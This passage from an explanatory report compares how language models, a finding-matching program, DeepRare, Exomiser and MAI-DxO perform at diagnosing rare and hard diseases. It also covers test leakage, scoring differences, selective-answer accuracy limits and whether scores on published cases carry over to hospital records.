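The small models were much better than this at telling diseases apart, but they too benefited from a few well-known ones. Most of them were 9 to 25 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the ultra-rare ones when accuracy was averaged over cases, but the ratio was only about 2 to 6 when it was averaged over diseases. The ratio fell almost entirely because the second average lowered accuracy on the less rare diseases. Accuracy on the ultra-rare diseases was low either way, at 0.7% to 4.6% per case and 1.3% to 4.9% per disease.

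Models may struggle with these diseases because few people have them or because little has been written about them. RareArena, a benchmark that Haichao Chen and colleagues published in 2026, takes its patients from published case reports. According to Jiang and colleagues, models tested on it were no less accurate on the rarer diseases. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between diseases to how often articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, mention each disease.

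Jiang and colleagues tried to control for how well known a disease is by comparing less rare and ultra-rare diseases with the same number of patients in their collection. About 95% of the per-disease gap remained. But the number of patients in a research collection only roughly indicates how much of a model's training data covers a disease, and a second comparison, which matched diseases one to one, had only 13 pairs. The two explanations are therefore still hard to separate.

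### Patients and disease profiles from the same papers

The matching program had the highest score on ultra-rare diseases, and it works in a much simpler way than a language model. It compares the patient's findings with profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share:

weight of a finding = log(number of diseases ÷ number of diseases with that finding)

A finding that occurs in 100 of the diseases has a weight of about 4.4, and one that occurs in 2,000 has a weight of about 1.5. The disease whose profile shares the most weight with the patient ranks first. The amount written about a disease matters little, as long as its profile is good.

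The disease profiles and the patient records both come from published papers. For 60.6% of the patients with ultra-rare diseases, the paper that described the patient is also a source for the disease's profile, so the program is partly matching the patient with a description of that same patient, which is a form of leakage. Without any correction for this, the program's Recall@1 on ultra-rare diseases was 49.4%.

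Jiang and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The milder correction removes a finding from the disease's profile if the patient's own paper is its only source. This gave the 25.6% in the table. The stricter correction removes every finding that the patient's paper supports, even if other papers report it, and reduced the score to 5.2%.

The true figure probably lies between these limits. The milder correction leaves some leakage, because a single curator created 98.7% of the patient records and also wrote a large part of the disease profiles. The stricter correction removes medical knowledge, because a finding that several papers report is a sign of the disease.

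Tests on other patients suggest a figure near the upper end of the range. The researchers ran the unchanged program on 243 ultra-rare cases from three collections assembled by other groups, and it got 23.0% of them right. Results varied widely between collections, from 53.8% in a Canadian one to 19.8% in one from a German university and children's hospital and none of 27 patients in another German one.

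The program's score of 25.6% is higher than that of every language model in the test, although chance could explain its lead over DeepSeek. With a score of 5.2%, it would be well behind DeepSeek and clearly better than only five of the eight small models. Nobody removed these patients' papers from the language models' training data, so comparing the 5.2% with DeepSeek's score doesn't show which is better at diagnosing a new patient.

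In a 2026 study in the *European Journal of Human Genetics*, Justin Reese and colleagues also found that general-purpose language models did worse than decision-support tools for rare diseases. One of the tools was Exomiser, which clinics already use. Exomiser normally combines a patient's findings with genetic data, but both groups tested it on findings alone.

### A limit on accuracy when a model answers only some cases

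A model with low overall accuracy could still be useful if its confidence were reliably higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. It would recommend its first suggestion only for the patients with the highest confidence and leave the others to a doctor. The highest accuracy it could reach on the selected patients depends on how many of its first suggestions are correct across all patients.

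Suppose there are *N* patients, the model's first suggestion is right for a share *p* of them, and it recommends an answer for a share *c*. It has *pN* correct answers in total, and it recommends *cN* answers. The number of correct recommendations can't exceed either figure:

correct recommendations ≤ min(*cN*, *pN*)

Dividing by the number of recommendations gives

accuracy of recommendations ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*)

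For Llama-3.1-8B on ultra-rare diseases, *p* is 4.6%, or 46 correct answers per 1,000 patients. If the model recommends an answer for 10% of those patients, or 100, at most 46 of the recommendations can be right, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Better calibration can't raise this 46% limit, because calibration doesn't change the answers.

A hospital can rearrange the formula to rule out models before testing their confidence. To reach 80% accuracy while answering 10% of cases, a model must be right on at least 0.8 × 10% = 8% of all cases. On ultra-rare diseases, all three DeepSeek configurations were that accurate, but none of the small or medical models in the study were. If the hospital accepts a list of five suggestions, Recall@5 replaces *p* and the limit rises, to 84% for Llama.

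Models can fall far short of the limit. At best, Llama got about 13% of its most confident tenth of answers right. If it had answered only 2% or 3% of cases, the limit would have been 100%, but its accuracy would have been about 11%. DeepSeek did much better, getting 69% to 79% of its most confident tenth right, depending on the version. For these figures, however, ties in confidence were resolved in the model's favour.

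The matching program can also select its best answers, but only with the right measure of confidence. Its score for each disease has two parts:

score = part shared by all diseases for this patient + part specific to the disease

The shared part depends largely on how many findings the doctor recorded. A patient with 40 findings will get high scores for many diseases, whether or not the top one is right. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes the shared part and leaves the top disease's lead. On the ultra-rare cases, the diagnosis was right for 45.8% of patients in the tenth with the highest scores and 81.0% in the tenth with the largest leads. The lead also worked better for Exomiser, whose top score was no use for choosing cases. Exomiser's accuracy was 29.0% in the tenth with the largest leads, compared with 13.3% overall.

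The 81.0% depends on the milder leakage correction and drops to 12.3% with the stricter one, so Jiang and colleagues don't treat it as a figure a hospital could rely on. The program also recommends its answer only when that answer has a large enough lead. This happened for none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, compared with about a quarter of those with more than 15. People at a first visit, or at a clinic that keeps brief records, would mostly get no recommendation.

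A large lead also doesn't show that the correct disease is in the catalogue. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues had a program match disease names in medical articles to catalogue entries, then deleted a quarter of the entries. The lead was worse than the top score at showing that an entry was missing. A patient whose disease is not yet in the profiles could therefore get a confident wrong answer.

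### DeepRare and hospital notes

Some newer systems give a language model access to tools. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, describe DeepRare, which combines language models with more than 40 tools and current sources of medical knowledge. It accepts notes, standard lists of findings and genetic test results. The researchers tested it on nine datasets covering 2,919 diseases, drawn from published literature, case reports and clinical centres in Asia, North America and Europe.

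Given lists of findings, DeepRare had an average Recall@1 (the share of cases where the correct diagnosis was ranked first) of 57.18%, which its developers reported as a 23.79% lead over the next-best method. On 168 cases that also included genetic data, it reached 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. These results don't contradict those of Reese and colleagues, who tested language models without the tools DeepRare uses. When experts reviewed the reasoning behind DeepRare's diagnoses, agreement was 95.4%.

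Jiang and colleagues object that DeepRare's evaluation neither separates diseases by prevalence nor controls for leakage. Leakage matters more for a system with access to current literature than for a fixed model. If a test case comes from a published report, the system could find that report during the test unless the developers had blocked it.

Language models have scored much lower on cases taken from hospital notes. Eiz AlDin and colleagues built MIMIC-RD from the notes of Boston hospital patients. They used a program to find mentions of rare diseases and kept those that at least three of four medical students confirmed. This left 145 of the program's 223 patients, with 192 rare diagnoses among them. The program then extracted the patients' other findings from their discharge summaries, and five language models used these findings to suggest ten rare diseases for each patient.

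| | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 22.6% |

These figures are per diagnosis. Per patient, Llama's Recall@1 was 19.3%, with a margin of error of about six points, and Llama was right about only one more patient than Qwen was. All five models are older open models, so the table is weak evidence of what current systems could do with the same notes.

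Medical training does not seem to guarantee better results on rare diseases. OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 with further training on medical text, did worse than the general-purpose Llama 3.3. Jiang and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction between two 8-billion-parameter models, with the medical model scoring 3.6% on ultra-rare diseases and the general-purpose model 4.6%.

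### Why 57% and 20% are not comparable

These scores come from different systems tested on different patients, so we can't conclude from them that DeepRare is almost three times as accurate as Llama, or that moving from case reports to hospital notes lowers scores by 37 percentage points. The MIMIC-RD patients have an average of 128 findings each, about ten times as many as patients in some public collections. Many of these findings are probably unrelated to the rare disease. For example, someone with a rare blood disorder may be in hospital for a broken hip, and the discharge summary will also describe the hip, the surgery and the patient's other illnesses.

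When a model's ten suggestions included the right disease, the patient's findings overlapped substantially with the disease's documented signs. Patients whose disease the models missed usually had at least one matching finding, but fewer of the typical ones. The same model would score higher on a collection in which every patient has the typical signs.

The choice of patients can greatly change a program's score. Jiang and colleagues ran the same matching program on three outside collections, and its Recall@1 ranged from 0 to 53.8%. That range is wider than the difference between DeepRare and the best model on MIMIC-RD.

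Scoring rules can also change the results. Reese and colleagues reported that Exomiser was right 35.5% of the time, while Jiang and colleagues found 21.2% on less rare diseases and 13.3% on ultra-rare ones. Jiang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if Exomiser ranked the responsible gene first among about 20,000. The two groups' patients also differed. Because Jiang and colleagues scored genes, their Exomiser results are not directly comparable with those of the language models in the first table, which named diseases.

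DeepRare's 57.18% is also an average over nine datasets. If each dataset counts equally, a small dataset of patients with typical signs affects the average as much as a large one of ordinary patients. A fair comparison would test all the systems on the same patients, give them the same findings, and score their answers by the same rule.

### Very hard cases and typical ones

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has had a different kind of test, with separate scores for very hard cases and more typical ones. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, in which one language model plays five doctors, including one who keeps a list of likely diseases, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests.

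In this benchmark, the system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to give a single diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the file doesn't contain a test result, this model invents a plausible one so that the system can't get a hint from a missing result. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

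The very hard cases are 304 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The more typical ones come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency department records, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these scores:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
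|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% | 47% |

The physicians could consult textbooks and online references on the very hard cases. Without these references, they scored 22%. They were generalists, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists, whom the study did not test. According to IT之家, most of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

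In the earlier study, Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether success on journal cases would carry over to everyday conditions. MAI-DxO scored only three points lower on the emergency cases, so its ability is not limited to cases selected by a journal.

The split doesn't show how accurate the system is on rare diseases, because a hard case doesn't always involve a rare disease. The journal chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and the diagnoses range from COVID-19 pneumonia to a tumour that causes low blood sugar in newborns. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Alcohol poisoning is common, but the circumstances made it hard to recognize. A rare disease can also be easy to diagnose if it has a distinctive sign that most doctors learn.

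Researchers could calculate a score for rare diseases from the same data by looking up the prevalence of each of the 304 diagnoses. If half were rare and the system got 83% of those right, the margin of error for that score would be about six percentage points. The journal cases still couldn't be used to measure how often the system raises false alarms, because every patient in them has a real and usually serious illness.

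### Published cases and hospital use

Researchers disagree about how far results from published cases apply in a hospital. One reason for doubt is that doctors write case reports after reaching the diagnosis, when they know which findings mattered and tend to include them. A doctor seeing the patient for the first time may not have looked for those findings.

Jiang and colleagues simulated this by deleting findings from their patients' lists, starting with the most informative, and rerunning DeepSeek-V4-Pro (without reasoning) and the matching program. The table shows Recall@1 on ultra-rare diseases.

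| | All findings | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Matching program | 25.6% | 16.6% | 13.9% |

DeepSeek lost more than two thirds of its accuracy when the most useful 30% of findings were removed from the lists. This is close to a worst case, because doctors wouldn't normally miss exactly those findings, but it shows how much the result on ultra-rare diseases depends on a thorough record.

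The published cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues checked for this by holding back the 56 most recent journal cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. The systems did at least as well on these as on the older cases, which suggests that memorization explained little of their success. The check covered models from 2025. GPT-5.5 is newer, so more of the cases may have been available when OpenAI trained it.

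The emergency department results are the best counterevidence. Besides MAI-DxO's 80%, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study. It identifies the model as o1, which is now old, and reports that the model also outperformed physicians in other tests, including one on 143 journal cases. So in both studies, AI outperformed doctors on hospital records as well as published cases.

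Semafor quotes the head of a medical AI company who thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to ask the best models for a second opinion, while epocrates advises doctors to use the models to supplement their own judgment until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

Models have outperformed physicians on real records of ordinary emergency patients, but the evidence for patients with rare diseases is weaker. The main hospital evidence on rare diseases is MIMIC-RD, which tested older models on long lists of partly irrelevant findings and did not compare them with doctors. Its low scores are consistent with case reports overstating the models' ability, but they could also mean that the task was nearly impossible. To find out, researchers could give the same current model and doctors both case reports and hospital records of patients with the same rare diseases.

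Even the emergency records are a limited guide to hospital use, because they contain only the questions that staff asked and the tests they ordered. The benchmark has to use invented answers and results for anything else. Microsoft is planning a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study will remove the need for invented results, but it won't show how well the system works at an unfamiliar hospital, because the MIMIC records also come from Beth Israel.

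The planned study could also provide evidence on rare diseases if it is large enough. In the MIMIC-RD sample, 145 of 1,000 patients had a rare disease. With 145 such patients, the new study's estimate of accuracy on rare diseases as a group would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points if accuracy were 50%. But many of these patients would already know about their rare disease and have come to the hospital for something else, so there would be far fewer new rare diagnoses.
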